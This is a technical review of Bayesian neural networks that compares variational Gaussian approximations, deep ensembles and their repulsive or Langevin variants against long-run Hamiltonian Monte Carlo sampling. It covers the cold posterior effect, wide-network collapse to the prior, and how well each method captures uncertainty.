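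The theorem does not extend to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues prove that with two hidden layers and enough neurons, a diagonal Gaussian can match any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired. But in their tests, training with the variational objective did not find such solutions. On two clusters of points, the learned Gaussians were often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters, and adding layers did not help. When they started from a Gaussian with the right uncertainty, training removed that uncertainty, so the objective is at least partly responsible.

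They then tested the practical consequences on a ship-propulsion dataset with 14 inputs. Each model started with five labelled examples and requested 50 more, each time choosing the one it was most uncertain about. The reference was exact inference in an infinitely wide network. The table gives root mean squared errors; always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

| Model | Hidden layers | Most uncertain examples | Random examples |
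|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference, infinite width | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Exact inference, infinite width | 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With one hidden layer, the diagonal Gaussian never selected examples from the clusters nearest the origin, which lie between the others, and it did far worse than choosing examples at random. With four layers, its uncertainty neither helped nor hurt the choice of examples.

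*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) is more optimistic about depth and presents a three-layer network with a diagonal Gaussian that becomes uncertain between clusters. This one example shows that training can avoid the failure, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Wide networks that ignore the data

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) show in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that as layers get wider, the predictions of the best diagonal Gaussian converge to those of the prior, as if there were no training data. The exact posterior still fits the data at any width. Their result applies to regression with Gaussian noise and odd activation functions such as tanh, where flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output.

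The proof begins by limiting the average output in terms of KL(q || p). If every weight had a mean of zero, the average output under independent weights would be zero too, so moving it takes nonzero means. These are costly, because the divergence includes half the sum of the squared means. For one hidden layer with M neurons and D inputs, this gives

|average output| ≤ (2/3) × √((1 + |x|²/D)/M) × KL(q || p)

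With |x|² = D and a divergence of 10, the bound is 0.94 for 100 neurons and 0.094 for 10,000. The exact posterior avoids this limit because its weights are correlated, and the product of correlated weights can have a large average even when each weight averages zero.

The proof then shows that the divergence of the best q stays bounded as the layers get wider. Setting q equal to the prior is always possible and makes the divergence zero, so the best q must improve on the prior's average fit by at least its divergence. That improvement is limited, because the likelihood has a maximum and the prior's average fit approaches a fixed value as the width grows.

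The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover networks of ordinary size. With one hidden layer, it requires a width much greater than N², which is 2.5 billion neurons for 50,000 examples. In practice, the collapse can happen at much smaller widths. On a dataset of two points with targets of −1 and 1, the average prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's for widths above 1,000. Coker and colleagues also construct a dataset on which ReLU networks do not revert to the prior. Still, the fit got worse with width on all the datasets they tried, with either kind of activation.

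Shen and colleagues cite both objections as reasons why many researchers doubted that variational learning could work in large networks, and they respond with experiments. Their 773-million-weight GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 12.6 when trained with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, so the IVON model clearly did not ignore its data. They also show a small example in which IVON's predictions become uncertain between clusters. An earlier version of IVON won a 2021 competition to match the exact posterior most closely, but it used an ensemble of Gaussians rather than a single one.

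This answers the practical form of Coker and colleagues' objection, at least for the architectures tested. The answer to Foong and colleagues is weaker, because good perplexity or accuracy on data similar to the training data is little evidence of how well the model estimates uncertainty far from it, and a single plotted example cannot show how IVON behaves in general.

### The cold posterior effect

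So far the exact posterior has served as the ideal. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, questioned this. They sampled from

p_T(w|D) ∝ [p(D|w) p(w)]^(1/T)

where T is a temperature. T = 1 gives the posterior, and a lower T gives a narrower "cold" posterior that counts every training example 1/T times. Suppose one setting of the weights gives a correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. At T = 1, this example favours the first setting by a factor of 1.8. At T = 0.1, it does so by a factor of 357.

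For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the posterior at temperature T = 1 predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD. Temperatures below 0.1 improved accuracy and NLL, and even T = 0.0001 did better than SGD. A network that classified film reviews did best at temperatures between 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo, so a Gaussian approximation cannot be the cause of the poor predictions at T = 1. On synthetic data generated from the model and its prior, T = 1 was best, which suggests that the model does not match the real data.

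One explanation for the cold posterior effect is data augmentation, in which training uses randomly cropped or mirrored copies of each photograph. The usual loss averages over these copies, so each photograph counts only once, although the copies may carry extra information. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that augmentation strengthens the effect when the copies do carry extra information. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) concludes from much longer sampling runs that the effect is largely an artefact of augmentation and that cooling can even hurt. According to *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), raising only the likelihood to a higher power is enough to correct for augmentation.

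Data augmentation does not fully explain the cold posterior effect. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) derived proper likelihoods for augmented data and still found the effect. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced it using augmentation, a bad prior or artificially curated data, each on its own.

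The other main explanation concerns the likelihood. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that standard models assume far more label noise than benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 contain. If the labels are almost certainly right, each should have more weight than it gets in the model, and lowering the temperature increases that weight. They show that in Gaussian process regression, the posterior at any temperature is the exact posterior under some modified prior. This equivalence does not hold for classification. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports that modelling label noise correctly removes only part of the effect.

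Wilson and Izmailov consider the effect neither surprising nor discouraging, because statisticians have long adjusted posteriors this way when a model is imperfect. Sommer and Rügamer attribute much of it to data augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and see no flaw in the posterior as a target.

A Gaussian approximation can add a cold posterior effect of its own. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared methods on three image datasets without augmentation. IVON and Bayes by Backprop improved markedly at low temperatures, while results for the Laplace approximation were mixed. Temperature had little effect on ensembles whose networks were trained together with a force that pushes their weights apart. The choice among four families of prior made little difference for any method. IVON and Bayes by Backprop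 also had the worst results overall, but the search over IVON's settings left out the initial curvature h₀, which strongly affects its results.

The correlated-weights example shows how the approximation can cause the effect. For familiar inputs, the diagonal Gaussian had a predictive variance of 0.38 instead of the exact 0.20, and cooling reduces this excess. Coker and colleagues suggest a related reason, that cooling may undo the prior's excessive pull in wide networks.

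### What tuning λ does

In IVON, the temperature is set through λ. If q could be any distribution, the minimiser of λE_q[ℓ(w)] + KL(q || p) would be proportional to

p(D|w)^(λ/N) p(w)

This is the posterior only if λ = N. IVON also narrows the prior as λ grows, so setting λ above N at fixed δ raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power λ/N. The result is a cold posterior with temperature T = N/λ. For example, λ = 500,000 with 50,000 examples gives T = 0.1.

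Wenzel and colleagues list variational methods that reduce the KL term to between 1/2 and 1/100,000 of its proper weight, which is equivalent to tempering only the likelihood. Shen and colleagues keep λ = N except when fine-tuning on small datasets. Whenever λ differs from N, the learned Gaussian approximates a tempered posterior, so disagreement between its samples no longer measures the uncertainty that Bayes' rule gives for the original model and prior.

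Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature on held-out data. This can improve predictions for inputs like those in the held-out set, but may worsen them for other inputs. In the correlated-weights example, T = 0.53 gives the correct variance of 0.20 for familiar inputs. For the unfamiliar input, the same temperature lowers the variance from 0.38 to 0.20, further from the exact value of 3.80.

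## Whether a fixed ensemble approximates the posterior

A single Gaussian captures the width of one basin and leaves out the others. The members of a fixed ensemble usually lie in different basins, but each is a single point and captures no width. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced the method as a non-Bayesian alternative, but many researchers now interpret it as Bayesian. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of pulse measurements, describes each member as a sample from the posterior. Hülskamp and colleagues likewise treat members as draws from distinct peaks of a tempered posterior. A weaker claim is that the members' average prediction is close to the posterior predictive, even if the members are not posterior samples.

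### Wilson and Izmailov's argument

Wilson and Izmailov made the weaker claim in 2020. A year later, in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2021), they defended it against nine objections. Their argument has four steps:

1. The goal is to compute the predictive integral, and sampling from the posterior is only one way to do so.
2. Predictions change little within a basin and a lot between basins, so a point in a new basin improves the estimate more than another point in the same one.
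3. Independent training runs usually end in different basins, at points with low loss in large regions of low loss.
4. Averaging such runs therefore approximates the posterior predictive well, often better than averaging draws from a single basin.

A few points chosen from different basins can approximate the posterior predictive better than the same number of exact posterior samples. Suppose two basins have equal posterior mass and predict probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, so the posterior predictive is 0.55. One point from each basin gives exactly 0.55. Two exact posterior samples fall in the same basin half the time, and their average is then off by 0.35. Wilson and Izmailov point out that people can usually use only 10 to 100 points, too few to include redundant ones.

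However, ordinary ensembles don't choose their basins deliberately, so two training runs can end in the same basin, as can two exact posterior samples. If there are thousands of basins, both rarely happen. The example shows why posterior samples are unnecessary, but it gives no reason to expect independent training to do better than sampling.

Wilson and Izmailov compared a fixed ensemble and a diagonal Gaussian with long-run sampling on a small regression problem, and the ensemble came closer to the sampling results. A conference reviewer of their paper objected that the sampling runs had started from ordinary trained networks, which could explain why they resembled an ensemble. The reviewer also thought an ensemble of Gaussians would have been a fairer comparison than a single Gaussian.

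The loss barriers and disagreement between independent runs support the third step well, but nothing in the training procedure enforces it. In *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, Francesco D'Angelo and Vincent Fortuin cite a 2020 study by Mario Geiger and colleagues in which the test error of an ensemble approached that of a single network as the networks grew. This result may depend on the set-up, since the infinite-width formulas discussed below still give ensemble members that disagree.

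### One basin with some width

Suppose a model with a single weight w predicts wx and is trained on ten observations at x = 1, with noise and prior variances of 1. The posterior variance of w is 1/(10 + 1), so its standard deviation is 0.30. The loss, including the prior's penalty, is a parabola in w, so every training run that converges reaches the same minimum, whatever its starting weight. The ensemble members' weights therefore have a standard deviation of 0, however many members there are.

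The ensemble's average prediction is still correct, and at x = 1 its predictive variance is 1 instead of 1.09. The error grows with distance from the data. At x = 10, the correct predictive variance is 10.1, while the ensemble still gives 1.

Wilson and Izmailov concede that an ensemble is often a silly approximation when the posterior has a single peak, but they argue that neural network posteriors have far more peaks than anyone will find by retraining. This is a good reason to expect ensemble members to differ. But each peak also has some width, which an ensemble doesn't capture because each member is a single set of weights.

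Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, state exactly what one has to assume to get the usual ensemble formulas for regression. The noise is Gaussian, the prior is the normal distribution that corresponds to the weight penalty, and the posterior is replaced by

q(w) = (1/M) Σₘ δ(w − wₘ)

where δ is a spike at the trained weights wₘ. They call this approximation crude. It matters little for predicting a new observation when data noise dominates, but it can seriously understate the uncertainty about the underlying curve.

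Their remedy keeps the trained members and replaces each spike with a Gaussian. They treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain, which gives a formula for the width γₘ that maximises the variational objective without further training. The averaged prediction stays approximately the same, and each member contributes an extra variance of

γₘ × (sum of the squared slopes of the output with respect to the uncertain weights)

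In the one-weight example, the best γ is 1/11. The slope at x = 10 is 10, so the extra variance is 100/11, or about 9.1, which is exactly the amount the ensemble lacked. Wilson and Izmailov's remedy, MultiSWAG, trains several SWAG Gaussians independently and averages over draws from all of them. Both methods are ensembles of Gaussians that restore width within each basin but still weight the basins equally.

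### Basins with unequal mass

Suppose one basin has 90% of the posterior mass and predicts 0.9, while another has 10% and predicts 0.2, with little variation in predictions within either basin. The posterior predictive is 0.81 + 0.02 = 0.83. If training reaches each basin equally often, the ensemble's average converges to 0.55 as members are added. A narrow Gaussian in the first basin gives about 0.90, which is much closer to 0.83.

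With five members, the ensemble's average is at least as close as the Gaussian's only if four or five of them end in the first basin, which happens by chance 19% of the time.

Which method is closer to the posterior predictive depends on how much posterior mass each basin holds. If the first basin holds a share m, the posterior predictive is 0.2 + 0.7m. The ensemble's limit is closer to this value than the Gaussian's when m is below 0.75, and equals it when m = 0.5.

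An ensemble weights its members equally, but small differences in average loss, or in the shape of the posterior around each solution, can give the solutions very different posterior weights. Wilson and Izmailov reply to this objection that different runs reach very similar losses and that the posterior has a similar shape around each solution. With 50,000 training examples, however, a gap of 0.0001 in the average loss is a gap of 5 in the total loss, which makes the posterior density 148 times higher at one solution than at the other. Similarly, a basin that is 1% wider than another in each of 1,000 directions has about 21,000 times the volume.

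Wilson and Izmailov also say that the objection disappears if one thinks of the ensemble as numerical integration. I don't think it does, because a numerical integral also needs a factor for each point, proportional to the posterior mass of the region that the point represents. Equal factors are right only if the regions have equal mass.

Still, unequal masses bias the average systematically only if heavier basins tend to predict something different from lighter ones. Sommer and Rügamer list the lack of principled weighting as a weakness of ordinary ensembles, along with the missing local uncertainty, and suggest weighting the samples as a possible improvement.

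### What happens as data accumulate

Bayesian averaging assumes that a single setting of the weights is right, and it concentrates on that setting as data accumulate. Some other ensemble methods combine models to represent something no single model can, and they keep doing so however much data there is. Wilson and Izmailov argue that deep ensembles belong with Bayesian averaging, because all the members fit the same model and, like the posterior, collapse onto one solution as the data grow.

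In the one-weight example the claim holds trivially, since the members coincide from the start. It can fail when there are several basins. Suppose the two basins start with equal mass and the second has an average loss 0.01 higher per training example. Its posterior mass relative to the first is then e^(−0.01N) for N examples. If training still ends in each basin half the time, the predictions are:

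| Training examples | Posterior mass of the second basin | Posterior predictive | Limit of a growing ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.895 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.900 | 0.55 |

The posterior weight of one basin relative to the other depends on the difference between their total losses, which grows with N, but gradient descent involves no such comparison. An ensemble therefore collapses only if more data removes the worse minimum, steers training away from it, or makes the predictions at the remaining minima agree. In experiments by Hülskamp and colleagues, disagreement between independent runs fell only slowly as training data grew, which also suggests that more data doesn't necessarily make an ensemble collapse.

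### What independent training samples

Wild and colleagues describe exactly where independent runs end up in an idealised setting. They study the problem of choosing a distribution Q over the weights to minimise

E_Q[ℓ(w)] + λ D(Q, P)

Here ℓ is the total training loss, P is a reference distribution such as the prior, and D measures how far Q is from P. λ now multiplies the penalty rather than the data term. When ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ = 1, this is the variational objective, and its minimiser over all distributions is the posterior. With λ = 0, steepest descent on the objective over all distributions is independent gradient descent from random starts, which is how a deep ensemble is trained.

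Their theorem covers gradient descent with infinitely small steps on a loss with countably many local minima, under some technical conditions. The probability that a member ends in a given minimum equals the share of random starts from which descent leads there. For example, if a loss in one weight has minima at −1 and 2, with a peak between them at 0.5, and the starting weights are standard normal, 69% of runs end at −1 and 31% at 2. Making the minimum at 2 much deeper would move most of the posterior mass there, but the shares of runs would not change as long as the peak stayed at 0.5.

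Real networks break some of these assumptions. Their minima form continuous sets, although Wild and colleagues say that the outcome still depends on the distribution of initial weights. Training also uses random batches, whose noise may favour wide basins. Wide basins may also attract more of the initial weights, so the share of runs that end in a basin can be related to its posterior mass, but need not equal it.

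With λ above zero and the Kullback–Leibler penalty, the corresponding algorithm adds random noise to every step. For the Bayesian case, with L the training loss including the prior and ε the step size, it is approximately

w ← w − ε∇L(w) + √(2ε) × standard normal noise

In the one-weight example, the noise balances the pull towards the minimum at a standard deviation of 0.30, which is the correct value. Each member converges to the posterior on its own if the run is long enough and the steps are small enough. Wild and colleagues call this a deep Langevin ensemble. Its members don't interact, so Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues are wrong to summarise the paper as requiring joint training and a term that encourages diversity.

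The better guarantee did not consistently improve predictions. Wild and colleagues compared ordinary ensembles, Langevin ensembles and a version with noise and repulsion on eight regression datasets. Ordinary ensembles had the best average test NLL on three datasets, Langevin ensembles on three and the repulsive version on two.

Wild and colleagues attribute this to the small number of members. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima, they trained 20 members by each of three methods from the same starting points. The members settled in the same minima under all three methods, and 16 of the 20 shared their minimum with no other member. Noise moved members around within a minimum but did not take them to another. A Langevin ensemble reaches the right proportion of members in each basin only if they can cross the barriers between basins, which could take far longer than anyone trains. Wild and colleagues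 know of no convergence rates that apply to posteriors with so many peaks.

### Making members repel each other

D'Angelo and Fortuin get the same limit without noise, by training the members together and adding a force between them. Member i moves by

wᵢ ← wᵢ + ε [∇log p(wᵢ|D) − Σⱼ∇k(wᵢ,wⱼ) / Σⱼk(wᵢ,wⱼ)]

where k(wᵢ,wⱼ) = exp(−|wᵢ − wⱼ|²/h) measures how close two members are. Both gradients are with respect to wᵢ. The first term is ordinary training with the prior's penalty. The second pushes the member away from its neighbours, and h sets how far this force reaches.

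This force works because its second term estimates the slope of the members' own log density. If the members are more concentrated than the posterior, the force pushes them apart, and if they are too spread out, the first term pulls them back. When the two densities match, the terms cancel and the members stop moving. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that the distribution of the members converges to the posterior as their number goes to infinity, where the density estimate becomes exact.

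Small ensembles can be far from this limit. In the one-weight example with two members and h = 0.1, the forces balance when each member is 0.16 from the minimum, so their standard deviation is 0.16, about half the correct 0.30. With h = 0.2, the repulsion is too weak to keep the members apart, and they merge at the minimum as in an ordinary ensemble. D'Angelo and Fortuin adjust h during training based on the distances between members, which worked better than a fixed value.

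Distance between weights can also be misleading, because networks that differ only in the order of their neurons compute the same function but hardly repel each other. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also tried repulsion between functions. They compared the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs, computed a force on those outputs and converted it into changes to the weights. On a small regression problem, only the methods that worked with functions gave suitably uncertain predictions between two clusters of data.

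The results on images were mixed. The table compares an ordinary ensemble with the two kinds of repulsion. The unfamiliar images were handwritten digits for networks trained to classify FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and house numbers for networks trained to classify CIFAR-10.

| Training data | Repulsion | Accuracy | NLL | AUROC from entropy | AUROC from disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
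| FashionMNIST | None | 91.1% | 0.129 | 0.958 | 0.975 |
| | Between weights | 91.2% | 0.128 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| | Between functions | 91.3% | 0.125 | 0.971 | 0.980 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 85.6% | 0.277 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| | Between weights | 85.9% | 0.276 | 0.838 | 0.735 |
| | Between functions | 84.9% | 0.282 | 0.791 | 0.758 |

Repulsion between functions improved every measure on FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10, it improved only the detection of unfamiliar images using disagreement, and the ordinary ensemble's entropy detected them better than either ensemble's disagreement did. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* concludes from this paper and the one by Wild and colleagues that ensembles with convergence guarantees do not beat ordinary ones, possibly because there are so many minima to find.

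According to *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024), the force in a repulsive ensemble can also act on a network's internal features or on the slopes of its output with respect to the input. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a repulsive ensemble to separate real astronomical detections from false ones. The force acts only during training, so prediction works as it does for an ordinary ensemble.

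### Exact posterior samples at infinite width

He and colleagues change each member separately instead. Their method is easiest to follow in the one-weight model, where a small change to training turns every member into an exact posterior sample. Each run adds its own random noise, with variance 1, to the ten targets. It also draws a starting weight w₀ from the prior, and the penalty pulls w towards w₀ instead of zero. The run then ends at

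w = [Σₙ(yₙ + noiseₙ) + w₀] / 11

The ten noise terms and w₀ each have variance 1, so w has variance 11/121 = 1/11, the same as the posterior's. This method comes from earlier work by Osband and colleagues and is exact only for models that are linear in their weights.

Very wide networks are almost linear in their weights near the random start, so one might expect the recipe to carry over. It does not, even without noise, because two different functions describe a wide network. One, K(x,x′), is the covariance between the untrained network's outputs at two inputs. The other, Θ(x,x′), is the neural tangent kernel, which determines how much fitting the output at one input changes the output at another. For squared error and a single training example (x₁,y₁) without noise, an infinitely wide network trained to convergence gives

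f(x) = f₀(x) + [Θ(x,x₁)/Θ(x₁,x₁)] × [y₁ − f₀(x₁)]

where f₀ is the untrained network. Bayes' rule has the same form, but uses a single function for both the initial covariance and the correction. In a standard network, K and Θ differ because Θ includes contributions from all the layers, while K matches the contribution of the last layer alone.

For example, let K be 1 at each input and 0.8 between them, and let Θ be 2 at each input and 1 between them. The variance of the output at the new input is then:

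| Method | Variance |
|---|---|
| Exact posterior, prior covariance K | 0.36 |
| Ordinary ensemble with unlimited members | 0.45 |
| Exact posterior, prior covariance Θ | 1.50 |

He and colleagues prove that the order is always the same, though the values can tie. To get the posterior for Θ, they add a random, untrained function δ(x) to each member. They build δ by drawing a second set of random weights, setting those of the last layer to zero, and multiplying each remaining weight by the slope of the untrained output with respect to the corresponding weight. Adding δ supplies the missing variance, so the untrained member has covariance Θ, and ordinary training then produces an exact posterior sample. The extra computation is negligible. With noisy targets, they also use the added noise and the pull towards the initial weights.

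In this result, the modification makes the members exact posterior samples partly by choosing a different prior, with more uncertainty than the one the original network implies. Someone who treats the random initial networks as the prior would use K, and in the example the ordinary ensemble is much closer to the resulting posterior than the modified ensemble is.

Whether more uncertainty helps depends on the data. On flight delays, the modified ensembles did slightly worse than ordinary ones when the test flights resembled the training flights, but better as the two diverged. When trained on handwritten digits and tested on a mixture of digits and letters, the modified ensembles had an error rate more than 15 percentage points lower among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.6. On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the two kinds of ensemble showed no clear difference. He and colleagues caution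 that their analysis assumes the networks' weights barely change during training, and that it leaves out corrections for finite width.

### A prior learned from the data

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues leave training unchanged and alter the prior. They use empirical Bayes, choosing the prior that gives the training data the highest probability instead of fixing it in advance, and they allow any distribution over the weights. The probability of the data is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so it is highest when the prior puts all its mass on weights that maximise the likelihood.

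All the weights allowed by such a prior have the same likelihood, so multiplying the prior by the likelihood and normalising leaves it unchanged. An ensemble of M maximum-likelihood networks, with probability 1/M on each, is therefore both a best prior and its own posterior. The ensemble's average prediction is exactly the posterior predictive under that prior.

Suppose three settings of the weights have likelihoods of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. With an even prior over all three, the probability of the data is 0.0167 and the posterior is 40%, 40% and 20%. With a prior split evenly between the first two, the probability is 0.02, the highest possible value, and the posterior equals the prior. Both results also hold for a 90/10 split between those two settings and for a prior with all its mass on the first, which is an ordinary single network.

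The proof requires that the likelihood has a positive maximum, that any prior is allowed and that the variational family includes the resulting posterior. It applies to a real ensemble only if every member also reaches the global maximum of the likelihood, which weight penalties and early stopping prevent. If one of two members has a total training loss 5 higher than the other, an even prior over the two gives the member with the higher loss a posterior probability of 0.7%, not 50%.

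The result is correct, but it gives little reason to trust an ensemble's uncertainty. It also applies to a single network, which expresses no uncertainty about its weights, and to five identical ones. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't identify which of the infinitely many best priors gives the best uncertainty, and that these priors arguably trivialise Bayesian inference. The theorem doesn't contradict Wild and colleagues, who keep the prior fixed.

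### Training randomness as a substitute for missing data

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, justify ensembles without choosing a prior. They start from the bootstrap, which repeatedly gives the training examples random weights and refits the model. They prove that, with enough data, the refitted models disagree as much as models drawn from the Bayesian posterior, where disagreement is measured as mutual information. In the one-weight example, refitting without the prior's penalty would give a standard deviation of about 0.3, close to the posterior's.

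For neural networks, they split the bootstrap disagreement into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to random starts and data order. An ordinary ensemble measures only the second part, but this was the larger one in their experiments, so they conclude that an ensemble captures most of the uncertainty the bootstrap would find.

The theorem does not fully support this conclusion. It assumes that the data determine one best setting of the weights and that every refit finds the best weights for its reweighted data. Under those conditions the random start has no effect, so all the disagreement comes from the data and an ordinary ensemble captures none of it. In neural networks, where training randomness dominates, the theorem no longer guarantees that the bootstrap matches the posterior. The experiments show what ensembles measure, but they cannot supply that guarantee.

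### Definitions and open questions

Some of the disagreement is only about the meaning of "Bayesian" and doesn't affect any method's predictions. If a Bayesian method must converge to the posterior for a fixed prior as the number of samples grows, ordinary ensembles don't qualify. Wilson and Izmailov correctly reply that Laplace and variational Gaussians fail the same test. They prefer to rank methods by how closely they approximate the posterior predictive. The reviewer of their earlier paper wanted to reserve the word for averages over something that can be interpreted as an approximate posterior. Whether a prior learned from the training data counts is also a matter of definition.

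Experiments are needed to determine how closely a five-member ensemble approximates the posterior predictive distribution in a network of practical size. The closeness depends on whether the share of training runs ending in each functionally distinct basin matches that basin's posterior mass, and on how much predictions vary within each basin. The limit theorems do not determine either factor, because they concern infinitely many members, infinitely long training or infinitely wide networks.

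Researchers also disagree about whether a closer approximation is worth having. Wilson and Izmailov acknowledge that ensembles can predict better than exact Bayesian averaging when the test data come from a somewhat different distribution than the training data. A good test score is therefore not evidence that an ensemble is close to the posterior, and a method that comes closer may predict worse.

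## How close each comes to long-run sampling of the posterior

We need a good estimate of the posterior predictive to measure how closely an ensemble or learned Gaussian approximates it. The best estimates so far come from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a long-run sampling method that assumes nothing about the shape of the posterior.

### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides without friction over a landscape whose height is the training loss L(w), including the prior's penalty. For each sample, it gives the particle a random momentum r, with one standard normal component per weight. It then simulates the motion for a set time and proposes the particle's final position as the new weights.

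A computer can follow the motion only in small steps. In each one, the slope of the loss changes the momentum and the momentum changes the weights. On the exact path, the total energy L(w) + ½|r|² would stay constant, but the steps introduce small errors. HMC corrects for them by accepting the proposed weights with probability

min(1, exp(energy at the start − energy at the end))

and otherwise counting the old weights again. For example, it accepts a proposal that raises the energy by 0.3 with probability 0.74.

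With this correction, the samples follow the exact posterior if the chain (the sequence of samples) runs long enough, which makes HMC a suitable reference for faster methods. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), poor choices of step size or path length either keep the chain among similar weights or make it reject too many proposals, and larger networks are more sensitive to these choices.

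### The 2021 reference study

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues produced a long-run reference sample of the posterior for *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*. Their main network was a ResNet-20 trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images without data augmentation. They replaced batch normalisation because it makes the likelihood of one training example depend on the others, and they used a smooth activation function, which raised the acceptance rate.

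Each sample took 70,248 steps, each requiring a gradient over the whole training set. Computing one sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains from different random starts, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. In total, the chains made about 61 million passes through the training data, compared with 25,000 for an ensemble of 50 networks.

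The two measures of closeness to the reference are agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and the reference choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images. If the method gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for an image and the reference gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, they agree on the class and have a total variation of 0.2.

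| Method, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Diagonal Gaussian, 50 draws | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Fixed ensemble, 50 members | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| SGD with added noise | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| The same with momentum and a cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |

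The first row shows roughly how close a method could be expected to get to the reference. Measured by total variation, the ensemble closed about 65% of the gap between a single network and that row, and the Gaussian closed about 47%. The Gaussian covers only one basin, and the ensemble came closer even though each of its members is a single point in weight space. Both were more confident than the reference. The two noisy versions of SGD, which approximate long-run sampling with less compute, came at least as close as the ensemble.

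These chains started from random weights rather than trained networks, so the comparison avoids one objection to Wilson and Izmailov's earlier experiment. It still doesn't include an ensemble of Gaussians, and the ensemble it does include has 50 members rather than the usual five. Izmailov and colleagues fitted the Gaussian with Adam, starting from a trained network, three years before IVON was published. A Gaussian learned with IVON might come closer to long-run sampling.

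In a flat slice through three samples from the same HMC chain, each sample appeared to lie on a separate peak of the posterior. A chain is extremely unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, so Izmailov and colleagues infer that the peaks connect outside the slice. The chain had explored a connected region of complicated shape whose weights gave varied predictions. With total computation held constant, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. Basins that look separate along straight lines may therefore belong to one curved region that HMC can travel through.

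### Did the chains cover the whole posterior?

Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within them to check whether the chains had explored the same distribution. The resulting statistic is close to 1 when the chains cover the same range. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but very large for some weights. They concluded that the chains had not mixed perfectly in weight space, but saw no evidence of a problem in the predictions. They also acknowledged that no such check can rule out large regions that every chain has missed.

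Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, reanalysed the published samples and reached a less favourable conclusion. All three chains chose the same class for 90% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but for less than 60% under some kinds of image corruption. To estimate how much disagreement a limited number of samples could cause, they built artificial chains by resampling the first chain with replacement. These artificial chains agreed on more than 94% of images in every test. The real chains therefore differed much more than sampling noise could explain, which suggests that each had explored only part of the posterior predictive and that further chains would find new parts.

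The 90% figure is not comparable with the 94.0% in the table, because it requires all three chains to agree, while the table compares one chain with the average of the other two. Still, the result makes the reference less reliable, especially for unfamiliar images. It does not by itself reverse the ranking of the ensemble and the Gaussian, since both are compared with the same reference. For the ranking to reverse, predictions from the missing parts of the posterior would have to be closer to the Gaussian's than to the ensemble's. The reference may also make ensembles look closer to the posterior than they are, because its three chains started from separate random points and each only partly explored the region it reached, which makes them somewhat like an ensemble.

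### A competition and a closer ensemble

A competition at the 2021 NeurIPS conference used HMC samples to score approximate methods. The organisers' website, *neurips bdl competition* (2021), describes two tracks with prescribed network architectures. The light track used CIFAR-10, and the extended track added medical images and regression problems. Shen and colleagues won both tracks with an ensemble of Gaussians trained using an earlier version of IVON.

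*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the organisers' summary, reports that all the winning entries represented several peaks of the posterior. The organisers take this as evidence that covering several peaks is relatively important, and that fixed ensembles should not count as a non-Bayesian alternative to single-peaked approximations. The first conclusion fits the 2021 reference study. The second needs more support, because the overall winner, unlike a fixed ensemble, had a Gaussian around each solution. Its win therefore doesn't show that single points at several peaks are enough.

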